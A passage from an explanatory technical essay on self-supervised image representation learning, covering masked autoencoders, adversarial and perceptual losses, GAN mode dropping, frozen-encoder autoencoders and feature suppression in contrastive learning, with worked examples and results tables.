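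Balestriero and LeCun then compared pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. Both autoencoders in a pair had the same ResNet-34 architecture. One was trained only to reconstruct images, while the other's loss also included the error of a classifier that took its code as input. The two reached the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but classification accuracy at a given reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

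A low reconstruction error is therefore little evidence that a classifier can use the code, just as it did not predict which codes would help Finn's robot push a block. But the better models were trained with labels, so the experiment proves that a useful code can also reconstruct images well, not that training without labels would find such a code.

### Hiding most of the image

Masked autoencoders are the best-known attempt to find one without labels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and remove 75% of them at random. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a collection of patches. It computes a vector for each remaining patch. A smaller decoder receives these vectors and a placeholder for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean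 squared error over the missing patches only. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder complete images.

The loss is still squared pixel error, but the network can no longer reduce it by copying. It has to predict the hidden patches from the visible ones, which makes some factors more salient than their variance alone would.

Suppose an image has seven patches, each summarised by one number. The first contains a strong texture with variance 9 that appears nowhere else. The other six contain the same weak signal from an object, with variance 1 in each patch. The autoencoder's code can hold only one number. Without masking, storing the texture removes 9 units of squared error and storing the object removes 6, so the autoencoder keeps the texture.

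Now hide each patch independently, leave it visible with probability $p$, and ask a linear decoder to rebuild all seven. The code can capture the texture only when the first patch is visible, so storing the texture removes $9p$ units of error on average. A code for the object adds up the signals from whichever of the six patches are visible, and the best decoder then removes

$$\frac{36\,p}{1+5p}$$

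units. With 75% of the patches hidden, $p = 0.25$, and the object removes 4 units while the texture removes 2.25. The object wins whenever more than 40% of the patches are hidden.

Gaussian noise cannot reverse the order in this way. If the input has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every number, storing a direction of variance $v$ removes $v^2/(v+\sigma^2)$ units of error, which always increases with $v$. At $\sigma^2 = 9$, for example, storing the texture removes 4.5 units and storing the object removes 2.4. Both amounts are smaller than without noise, but the texture still comes first. More generally, Balestriero and LeCun prove that for linear models, adding equal Gaussian noise to all pixels doesn't change the predictions of the best classifier built on the code, whatever the task.

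Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, describe the difference as one between two penalties. For linear models, Gaussian noise amounts to a penalty on large weights. Masking with probability $m$ turns the loss into

$$\lVert X - (1-m)XAB \rVert^2 + m(1-m)\,\lVert GAB \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the encoder, $B$ is the decoder, and $G$ contains the correlations between pixels in the same patch but none between patches. The second term is relatively large for a code that relies on one patch and smaller for one that averages over several. In linear models trained on CIFAR-10, masking led the network to use more distant pixels than either plain reconstruction or Gaussian noise did. On street scenes reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, small codes from masked autoencoders also predicted depth better than small codes from ordinary ones.

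The result about Gaussian noise depends on averaging over many noisy copies of each image. Esser and colleagues describe a linear autoencoder trained on a single noisy copy of each image, where each image has more pixels than there are images in the training set. The best solution in that case does depend on the noise and differs from PCA.

### Why the best mask depends on the images

Masking favours whatever recurs across patches, whether or not it is the object. If we replace the texture in the seven-patch example with a change in lighting that affects the same six patches as the object, with variance 1.5 in each, the lighting and the object lose the same proportion of their value at every masking rate, so the lighting's value stays higher. An object confined to one patch does no better than the texture did. Bizeul and colleagues point out that a random mask can hide a small object completely,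 leaving nothing to predict it from.

The useful amount and shape of masking therefore vary with the images. Balestriero and LeCun calculated how masking with several patch sizes changes their alignment measure. On CIFAR-100, where alignment had been poor, masking improved it, mostly for small codes. On images of Arabic digits without backgrounds, alignment was already high, and masks of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels reduced it. One can use their theory to identify kinds of noise that will have no effect on any task, but one must know the task to tell whether other kinds will help.

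He and colleagues found large differences on ImageNet too. A linear probe on their encoder reached between 54.6% and 73.5% accuracy, depending on the share of patches hidden. The best share was 75%, and hiding large blocks instead of scattered patches at that share lowered the accuracy to 63.9%.

That 75% became the usual setting, but Bizeul and colleagues found that it was not the best choice on any of five smaller data sets. They also tried hiding principal components instead of patches. Each component extends over the whole image, so hiding some of them rarely removes every trace of an object. The encoder receives an image built from the visible components, and the network predicts the values of the others. Linear probes gave these accuracies:

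| Data set | 75% of patches hidden | Best share of patches hidden | Best share of variance hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.7% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 11.5% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Skin lesions | 72.4% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| Blood cells | 73.4% | 78.6% | 95.5% |
| Tissue samples | 83.4% | 86.4% | 96.8% |

The encoders were small, which helps explain the low figures on TinyImageNet. The last two columns also depend on labels, because the researchers chose how much to hide by comparing accuracy on the later task. When they drew a new share at random for every batch of images, hiding components still beat hiding patches on all five data sets, with accuracies of 16.9% and 7.5% on TinyImageNet. Hiding about 20% of the variance was best or close to best on every data set, so this setting may need less adjustment for new images.

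These gains also show the limits of the linear theory. Principal components are uncorrelated, so a linear model can't predict the hidden ones from the visible ones. Bizeul and colleagues attribute the task's success to nonlinear dependencies between components, which PCA does not capture.

### What a linear probe misses

Most of these comparisons freeze the encoder and test it on object classes. Masked autoencoders look much better after fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples to adjust the encoder's weights. In He and colleagues' main test on ImageNet, a masked autoencoder reached 73.5% accuracy with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. The same network trained on the labels from scratch reached 82.5%. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a rival encoder trained by comparing views, also describes masked autoencoders as strong starting points for fine-tuning.

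Fine-tuning also removes most of the differences in accuracy between masks. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) trained a second network to choose which patches to hide. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 63.7% to as much as 68.8%, but fine-tuned accuracy stayed at about 83.3%.

One possible explanation is that the encoder had already captured the classes in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. The probe's lower accuracy isn't obviously due to a lack of space, since He and colleagues' large encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each patch of 768 pixel values. The argument from PCA concerns codes much smaller than the image, so it doesn't carry over directly. But fine-tuning also trains the encoder on more than a million labels, and an encoder trained from scratch on labels alone reaches 82.5%. The gain after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show how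 much class information the encoder had captured beforehand.

The slow learning of low-variance directions may still matter in large encoders. In results from MMPretrain, an open-source library of image models, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 70.7% after 400 passes through the training images to 73.7% after 800 and 75.5% after 1,600.

The choice of layer also matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, found that the most useful features in a masked autoencoder with 32 encoder blocks could appear as early as the 20th. They suspect that the decoder was too small to reconstruct the pixels alone, so the last encoder blocks helped. When they increased the decoder from 8 blocks to 32, accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in the representation rose from 35.3% to 55.8%, which supports this explanation.

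Yang and colleagues combined a deeper decoder with larger masked blocks and several vectors for the image as a whole in a model called Pixio, which they trained on 2 billion web images. Its training target is still pixels. With its encoder frozen and a linear readout, Pixio estimated the depth of indoor scenes within the standard tolerance 90.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a somewhat larger DINOv3 encoder. The two were almost equal in a standard test of labelling every pixel by object type, and Pixio averaged 78.4 across four sets of robot tasks, compared with 75.3 for DINOv3.

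Pixio trailed DINOv3 at classifying ImageNet images with a linear probe, although fine-tuning just the last encoder block narrowed the gap considerably. The comparison favours DINOv3, since ImageNet photographs made up about a tenth of its training data and Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any in Pixio's. Even so, the pattern fits Balestriero and LeCun's account. Depth depends on the layout of the whole scene, and much of the information a pixel loss rewards is useful for estimating it, even where that information is a nuisance for classifying objects.

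The training images also affect which factors are easy to read. Yang and colleagues trained their method on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and on their own web collection, using the same total number of training samples. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, the ImageNet version reached 77.2% on ImageNet classes and the web version 59.5%. The web version did better on indoor depth, with an error of 0.321 compared with 0.395 for the ImageNet version.

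## A learned loss that restored the ears of generated heads

Masking changes what an autoencoder has to predict, but the loss still adds up errors pixel by pixel. The textbook's third response was to change the loss. Its example comes from *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, by Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015). They made 4,000 short training clips of computer-generated heads, each turning about a vertical axis at a random speed of up to 30 degrees per frame. A network received five 150-by-150-pixel frames and predicted the sixth. Its encoder, which included an LSTM (a recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame), summarised the five frames in 1,024 numbers. A decoder drew the predicted frame from those numbers.

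With squared error as the only loss, the network got the angle and overall shape of the head right, but the pictures were blurred and largely lacked eyes and ears. When Lotter and colleagues added a second loss, with a weight of only 0.0002, the network drew sharp faces with eyes and ears.

The textbook attributes the missing ears to their low contrast with the surrounding skin. Uncertainty about the ears' position probably contributed too, since networks trained on squared error tend to blur whatever they can't predict exactly. Suppose the edge of an ear is a line one pixel wide and 0.2 darker than the skin, and it is equally likely to lie in any of five neighbouring positions. Along one row of pixels, leaving out the line gives a squared error of 0.04. Drawing it in a guessed position gives 0.064 on average, because a wrong guess makes two pixels wrong. Darkening all five positions by 0.04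 gives 0.032. Squared error therefore favours a faint smudge that no real face has.

### Training against a second network

The added loss came from generative adversarial training, which *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced. It uses two networks. The generator $G$ produces images, and the discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Lotter and colleagues used a conditional version, in which the discriminator also receives the five earlier frames. Training repeats three steps:

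1. The generator predicts the sixth frame for a batch of $n$ clips.
2. The discriminator scores the true frames $x_i$ and the predicted frames $\hat{x}_i$, and training adjusts its weights to separate the two groups better.
3. Training adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator's scores for the predicted frames go up. The gradient passes back through the discriminator to the pixels, so it contains information about which changes to the picture would raise the score.

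Leaving the earlier frames out of the notation, the two losses are

$$L_D = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log D(x_i) + \log(1 - D(\hat{x}_i))\big], \qquad L_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(1 - D(\hat{x}_i)).$$

If the discriminator gives true frames a probability of 0.9 and predicted frames 0.1, then $L_D$ is 0.105. If it can't tell them apart and gives both 0.5, $L_D$ is 0.693.

Early in training, the discriminator classifies nearly every predicted frame correctly, so $D$ is close to 0 and the generator's loss, $\log(1-D)$, is almost flat. This gives the generator a weak training signal. With respect to the raw score that the discriminator converts into a probability, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ has size $D$, while the slope of $\log D$ is $1-D$, which is 99 times as large at $D = 0.01$. Lotter and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise $\log D$, as the 2014 paper had done,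 and added this term to the squared error with the weight of 0.0002.

A rough calculation shows how such a small weight could restore an ear. Suppose the ear covers 375 of the 22,500 pixels and differs from the skin by 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Omitting it adds only 0.00004 to the mean squared error. If each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.1, no single pixel is enough to detect the ear. But a filter in the discriminator can add up all 375 pixels. The ear changes that sum by 18.75, nearly ten times the standard deviation of about 1.9 from independent random variation. Training can find such a filter because ears have a recognisable shape and a consistent position, the two reasons the textbook gives.

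Suppose drawing the ear raises the discriminator's output from 0.1 to 0.5. This lowers $-\log D$ by 1.6, or 0.0003 after weighting, which is about eight times the ear's contribution to the squared error.

Under an adversarial loss, a detail is salient if it helps the discriminator separate training images from generated ones. Nobody has to list these details in advance, and they change during training, because a detail stops helping the discriminator once the generator gets it right. The experiment still relied on human judgment, since Lotter and colleagues chose the weight of the adversarial term by looking at the predicted faces. They also had to train the generator on squared error before adding that term.

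### What the representation contained

The software that made the heads controlled their shape with a set of principal components, so the researchers knew the latent factors of every face. They fitted a linear regression from the 1,024 numbers to these factors and compared the two predictive networks with an autoencoder. The autoencoder had the same architecture and training clips but received all six frames and rebuilt the last one. The table gives $r^2$, the share of each factor's variance that the regression recovered:

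| Factor | Prediction, squared error | Prediction, both losses | Autoencoder, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting angle | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Rotation speed | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.927 |
| Shape component 1 | 0.877 | 0.873 | 0.834 |
| Shape component 2 | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.772 |
| Shape component 3 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.655 |
| Shape component 4 | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.635 |

The adversarial loss made almost no difference to the scores, so although it greatly improved the pictures, there is no sign in these results that it made the representation more informative. Predicting the next frame instead of rebuilding the current one raised the score for every factor, by 0.04 to 0.07.

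The textbook's caption goes beyond this evidence by attributing the missing ears to a failure to represent them. The regression did not test for ears, so it can't show whether the code represented them. But if every head in the training set had ears, the code didn't need to record their presence. Given the head's angle and shape, the decoder could have drawn ears using its learned weights. The adversarial loss may mainly have trained the decoder to do this.

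In a second test, the researchers took 50 new faces at 12 angles, trained a classifier to identify them from the representation at some angles, and tested it at others. The network trained on squared error alone was the most accurate for every size of training set. The network trained on both losses did moderately worse, but still better than the autoencoders.

Lotter and colleagues suggest that a new kind of error explains the difference. When the adversarial network made a mistake, it often drew a realistic face that seemed to belong to a slightly different person, and a larger adversarial weight made this worse. In the earlier example, a sharp line in the wrong place has 2.5 times the squared error of a smudge, but it looks more like a real face. The discriminator had the earlier frames, so in principle it could have learned to detect a change of identity, but matching a face across a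 rotation is difficult even for people.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

The loss can also come from a network already trained for another purpose. A perceptual loss compares the internal features that a fixed image classifier computes for the original image and the reconstruction, so a pixel error counts only if it changes those features. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) combined such a loss with an adversarial one to train an autoencoder that compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels to 512 numbers.

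The most widely used version is LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and Efros (2018) presented in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It computes

$$d(x, \hat{x}) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(\hat{x})) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi^l_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer, and $w_l$ gives each feature a weight. The researchers collected people's judgements of which images looked more alike and used them to set the weights. Deep features agreed with these judgements much better than earlier measures such as squared error did.

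With this loss, salience depends on the people who chose and labelled the classifier's categories and on those who compared the images. The loss can therefore miss details that neither group had reason to care about. For instance, if a classifier was not trained to read serial numbers, its features may hardly change when one digit changes.

### Objects that adversarial generators leave out

A generator that never draws ears is easy to catch, because every real head in the training set has them. People in front of churches are a harder case, since many real photographs of churches have nobody in them. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

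$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of an image in the training data and among the generator's images. A head without ears never occurs in the data, so its score is 0. Suppose that a fifth of church photographs include people, and that a generator never draws them but is otherwise perfect. Each of its images then scores 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, which is close to the 0.5 of an undetectable image. A badly drawn person would score close to 0. Unless the generator can draw people well, leaving them out gives it a better score.

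Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found omissions of this kind. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 object classes, and compared the area that each class covered. A generator trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. To summarise such differences for a whole model, they calculated

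$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the areas in generated ($g$) and training ($t$) images. For bedrooms, this distance fell from 428.4 for an older generator, WGAN-GP, to 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

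Area statistics alone can't distinguish a missing person from one too distorted for the segmentation network to recognise. So Bau and colleagues took real photographs and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. The later layers can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if an object is missing from the best match, the whole generator can't produce it either. In the matches, plausible scenery replaced large human figures and fences. The search might have missed a better match, but it recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly.

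In theory, adversarial training ends with the generator matching the training data, including any people in it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof of this does not apply to neural networks, because it assumes that training changes the generator and discriminator functions directly, while in practice training changes their weights. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a result that a discriminator of realistic size cannot, in general, detect that parts of the data are missing from the generator's output.

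However, the objective may not be the main cause. In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020), generators left out almost nothing once the researchers removed the randomness from training. Those generators also overfitted their training images, so removing the randomness is not a practical remedy.

### Frozen encoders in image autoencoders

In many current image generators, a diffusion model turns random noise into an autoencoder's code step by step, and the autoencoder's decoder turns that code into a picture. The usual autoencoder, SD-VAE, compresses a 256-by-256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Designers commonly train such autoencoders with a pixel loss, LPIPS and an adversarial loss together. Each loss defines salience differently, and the designer chooses how much weight each one gets.

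Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, kept these three losses but used them to train only the decoder. The encoder was an existing network with frozen weights, such as DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3. It produces 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, as many numbers as the image contains, so the code's length no longer forces it to leave anything out. They measured reconstruction with rFID, which applies the same formula as Bau's distance to the features of an image classifier. Generation has a matching measure, gFID, and lower is better for both:

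| Encoder | Reconstruction (rFID) | Generation (gFID) | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 7.13 | 8.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.16 | 16.14 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2, trained on images and captions | 0.53 | 6.69 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 4.81 | 84.5% |

The masked autoencoder gave the best reconstructions but the worst generated images, while DINOv2 gave the best generated images. DINOv2 also had a lower rFID than SD-VAE, so Zheng and colleagues argued that encoders trained to recognise content keep enough detail to rebuild images.

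That conclusion depends on the measure. rFID compares two collections of images, so a reconstruction can have the wrong colours and still fit the collection well. LPIPS compares each image with its own reconstruction. By that measure, *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) found that DINOv2 reconstructed images worse than SD-VAE, although it too found that DINOv2 generated better images. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports colour shifts and missing fine textures when a decoder uses only the last layer of a frozen DINO encoder. *DecQ* (2026) adds vectors to the code to better preserve background colours, lettering and textures.

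The loss of this information makes sense given how the encoder was trained. DINOv2's training compares views of an image, some of them recoloured, so exact colour has little salience. The people who chose how to alter the views largely determined what the last layer keeps. The decoder's training losses apply later and can only affect how it uses the information that remains. Other networks also influence the decoder's training, since LPIPS relies on a classifier and the discriminator of Zheng and colleagues contains a frozen DINO network. An adversarial loss can also reward the decoder for filling gaps with invented but plausible detail.

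Much of the missing detail was in the encoder's earlier layers. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added together the outputs of the last *K* layers, which keeps the code the same size. With 23 layers of DINOv3, the typical pixel error was about 4.5% of the brightness range, down from 11% with the standard method, which uses only the last layer. (The paper gives these as signal-to-noise ratios of 27.03 and 18.93 decibels.) Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 85.4% to 85.2%.

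The extra detail made the codes harder to generate. Without guidance, gFID was best with about one layer, at 1.50, and worsened to 3.01 with 23. Guidance steers a generator away from the predictions of a weaker one, and with it gFID was best with seven layers, at 1.06. Choosing *K* is therefore another decision about salience, which the designer made here by measuring the quality of generated images.

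Singh and colleagues also trained a model to predict what a moving robot's camera would record next. When the model used the last-layer code, the predicted frames flickered, and the number of windows could change within a quarter of a second. Each frame could look plausible without matching the one before it, much like the 2015 faces that drifted towards another person. The full method reduced the flicker and lowered a standard measure of video error from 312 to 106. It also changed other parts of training, but Singh and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to the earlier layers, which keep the texture and geometry that consecutive frames share.

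## Digits laid over photographs in contrastive learning

Like DINOv2's training, contrastive learning compares altered views of an image. It has no decoder and never compares pixels. The encoder only has to produce codes that show which two views came from the same image. Researchers have used contrastive learning to study how one factor can displace another in a representation.

### The contrastive loss

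SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two views of each, usually by cropping and recolouring at random. The encoder turns the $2N$ views into vectors $z_1, \dots, z_{2N}$. If view $j$ comes from the same image as view $i$, the loss for view $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

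Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. View $j$ is the positive example, and the other $2N-2$ views are the negatives. A low temperature $\tau$ makes the most similar negatives dominate the sum.

With a batch of 256 images and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.02 if the positive has a similarity of 1 and all 510 negatives have a similarity of 0. If the encoder gives one other image in the batch the same vector, that image's two views are negatives with a similarity of 1, and the loss is 1.1. An encoder that gives every view the same vector has a loss of 6.2.

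The loss therefore rewards encoding facts that are the same in both views of an image but differ between images. If an alteration changes a fact, encoding that fact makes the two views harder to match. Whoever chooses the alterations largely decides which factors are salient.

### What recolouring removes

Two crops of a beach photograph contain much the same mix of colours, and few other photographs in the batch share that mix, so an encoder can match the crops by colour without recognising anything in them. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) gives this as the reason SimCLR recolours its crops. Without recolouring, SimCLR's representations are much worse at distinguishing objects.

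Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, measured the effect on computer-rendered scenes with known factors. Each scene contains one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight and in front of a coloured background. They trained encoders with different alterations and tried to predict each factor from the resulting codes. The score for object class comes from a linear classifier, for which guessing would give about 0.14. The other scores are $r^2$ from a nonlinear regression:

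| Alteration | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With crops alone, the code records the background hue perfectly but hardly anything about the object's class. Adding colour distortion to the crops removes the hue and raises the class score to 0.97.

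A code that lost the object's hue would be useless for sorting tomatoes by ripeness or reading a traffic light. But when von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered each scene again with new hues, instead of distorting the finished image, the code still predicted the object's hue with a score of 0.30. This is probably because the object's hue in these scenes depends partly on what the object is.

### A theorem about content and style

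Von Kügelgen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training on altered views keeps exactly what the alterations leave alone. They call the unaltered factors content, $c$, and the factors that may change style, $s$. An image is $x = f(c, s)$ and its altered version is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. The encoder $g$ outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

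$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how widely they spread. The contrastive loss approximates this objective when there are very many negatives. The theorem says that any smooth encoder at the minimum satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Its code then determines every content factor and depends on style only as far as content predicts it.

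To prove this, they first construct a function of content alone that gives both views the same code and spreads the codes evenly over all possible values. No function can do better on either term of the loss, so every minimiser must do both. An encoder that depended on style would sometimes give the two views different codes, so no minimiser can depend on style. Finally, they show that a smooth function of content whose outputs are evenly spread must be invertible, so it keeps all the content.

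The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The factors must be continuous, and the image must determine all of them, which fails when one object hides another. The alteration must leave content exactly unchanged and have some chance of changing each style factor. The designer must know how many content factors there are. The result applies only to the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data.

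In simulations with five content and five style factors, a regression recovered content with an $r^2$ of at least 0.98. For style, $r^2$ was 0.06 or 0.07 when all the factors were independent, 0.37 when factors were correlated within each group, and 0.80 when content also influenced style. A task that needs a style factor may therefore still succeed if content predicts that factor.

The rendered scenes fit the theorem less well. Colour distortion doesn't change an object's class, so class counts as content, yet the class score with colour distortion alone was only 0.42. It was 1.00 with newly rendered hues. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to design changes to finished images that leave a chosen factor intact.

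### Digits, photographs and random bits

Chen and colleagues built three data sets in which SimCLR loses one factor that the views share because they also share another. According to the theorem, this effect, called feature suppression, shouldn't happen. The data sets let them control how strong the competing feature is.

For one data set, they assigned a handwritten MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph and overlaid nine copies of it at fixed positions. They then cropped and recoloured the result as usual. Both views of a photograph are likely to contain the same digit, and recolouring doesn't change its shape. The researchers varied the number of distinct digit images. When there are few, the digit is little help in matching views because many photographs in a batch share the same one, but when there are many, it nearly identifies the photograph.

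As the number of distinct digits grew, linear probes on SimCLR's representation became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head, a small network that SimCLR places between the encoder and the loss, hardly affected this. A network trained on the ImageNet labels was almost as accurate with many distinct digits as with few, so the objects were still recognisable under the digits.

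Another data set shows two digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One is always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranges from 20 to 80. After training, the researchers placed a single small digit on the canvas and tested whether a linear probe could identify it:

| Width of the other digit in training | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
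| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network reaches about 16.5% accuracy on the small digit, so the representation learned at the higher temperature keeps almost no information about it. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR's accuracy held steady with up to eight digits of equal size on the canvas, so crowding isn't the cause. Cropping alone can't explain the loss either, because the size of the neighbouring digit doesn't change how likely a crop is to cut off the small one.

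The outcome resembles the missing ping-pong ball, but the mechanism differs. A reconstruction loss includes the error at every pixel of a missing ball, however well the decoder draws the rest of the image, but leaving out a digit doesn't increase a contrastive loss if the large digit is already enough to distinguish the images.

For the remaining data set, Chen and colleagues added channels to each image besides red, green and blue. Each extra channel is all 0s or all 1s, and together they encode a random binary number. The alterations that produce the two views leave these channels unchanged, so both views carry the same number. A few such bits sharply reduced the accuracy of linear probes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely.

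### Why a few shared bits are enough

Suppose the encoder reads only the random bits, and that views with different bits add nothing to the loss. The only errors left come from other images in the batch that happen to have the same bits. For a batch of 256 images, the averages are:

| Shared random bits | Other images with the same bits | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 |
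| 8 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With 16 bits, an encoder that also learned to recognise the object could lower its loss by at most 0.004, compared with 6.2 without the bits. The encoder therefore gets almost no gradient for learning about objects when the bits are present.

Larger batches help very little, because each additional bit doubles the batch size needed to produce the same number of chance matches. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. They also tried several contrastive losses and a memory of negatives from earlier batches, without success. A lower temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy when there were no random bits. BYOL, which uses no negatives, had the same weakness in a preliminary test.

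This also explains part of the gap between the theorem and the experiments. The random bits and the object are both content, so an encoder that maximised entropy would keep both. But a batch of 256 images contains at most 256 distinguishable ones, so the loss can't measure more than 8 bits of entropy.

Chen and colleagues also ran the random-bit test on a variational autoencoder, a model that adds noise to its code and rebuilds the image from it. The bits affected it far less than they affected contrastive learning. They don't help a decoder draw the digit, so encoding the digit reduces the reconstruction loss by as much as it would without them.

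A visible mark can have the same effect as artificial random channels. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which every CIFAR-10 image had its own small watermark in the top-left corner. SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero with the watermarks and declined much more slowly without them.

### A low loss with a feature missing

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that suppression remains possible even with infinitely many negatives, so batch size isn't the whole explanation. They assume that the code is a point on a sphere and that each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs only the colour feature then gives both views the same code and spreads the codes evenly over the sphere, which minimises the loss. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same minimum, and so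 does one that retains information about both.

The result of Robinson and colleagues is compatible with the theorem about content and style. The theorem applies to a code with as many dimensions as there are content factors, whereas their sphere has room to spread out only one feature evenly.

They then trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of simple images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. The loss is therefore a poor guide for choosing an encoder when the task depends on shape, although this correlation across settings doesn't prove that lowering the loss caused the extra errors.

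Harder comparisons change which features the encoder learns. If the negatives for a red circle are mostly other red shapes, colour can't separate them and the encoder has to use something else. Robinson and colleagues made the comparisons harder by lowering the temperature, and separately by choosing negatives whose codes were already similar. Either way, the encoder represented shape and texture better but colour worse. They also proved that in the extreme case, where positives and negatives always agree on a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature.

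To avoid this exchange, they proposed implicit feature modification. It moves the code of the positive away from the current view and moves the codes of the negatives towards it, which weakens whatever features the encoder is using to tell them apart. For a view with code $v$, a positive $v^+$ and negatives $v_i^-$, the loss becomes

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i \exp\big((v \cdot v_i^- - v \cdot v^+ + 2\varepsilon)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

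With $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the modification makes each negative count about seven times as much relative to the positive. In the earlier batch of 256 images, the loss of a perfectly separated view rises from 0.02 to 0.16, so learning further features can again reduce the loss. Training uses the average of the original and modified losses.

On Trifeature, this improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on natural images were smaller, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%. On lung scans, the $r^2$ for predicting a measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to as much as 0.615.

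### Short codes and small weights

When several encoders reach the same minimum loss, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, study this with a linear encoder and a simplified contrastive loss. To model simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, they choose the lowest-loss encoder whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

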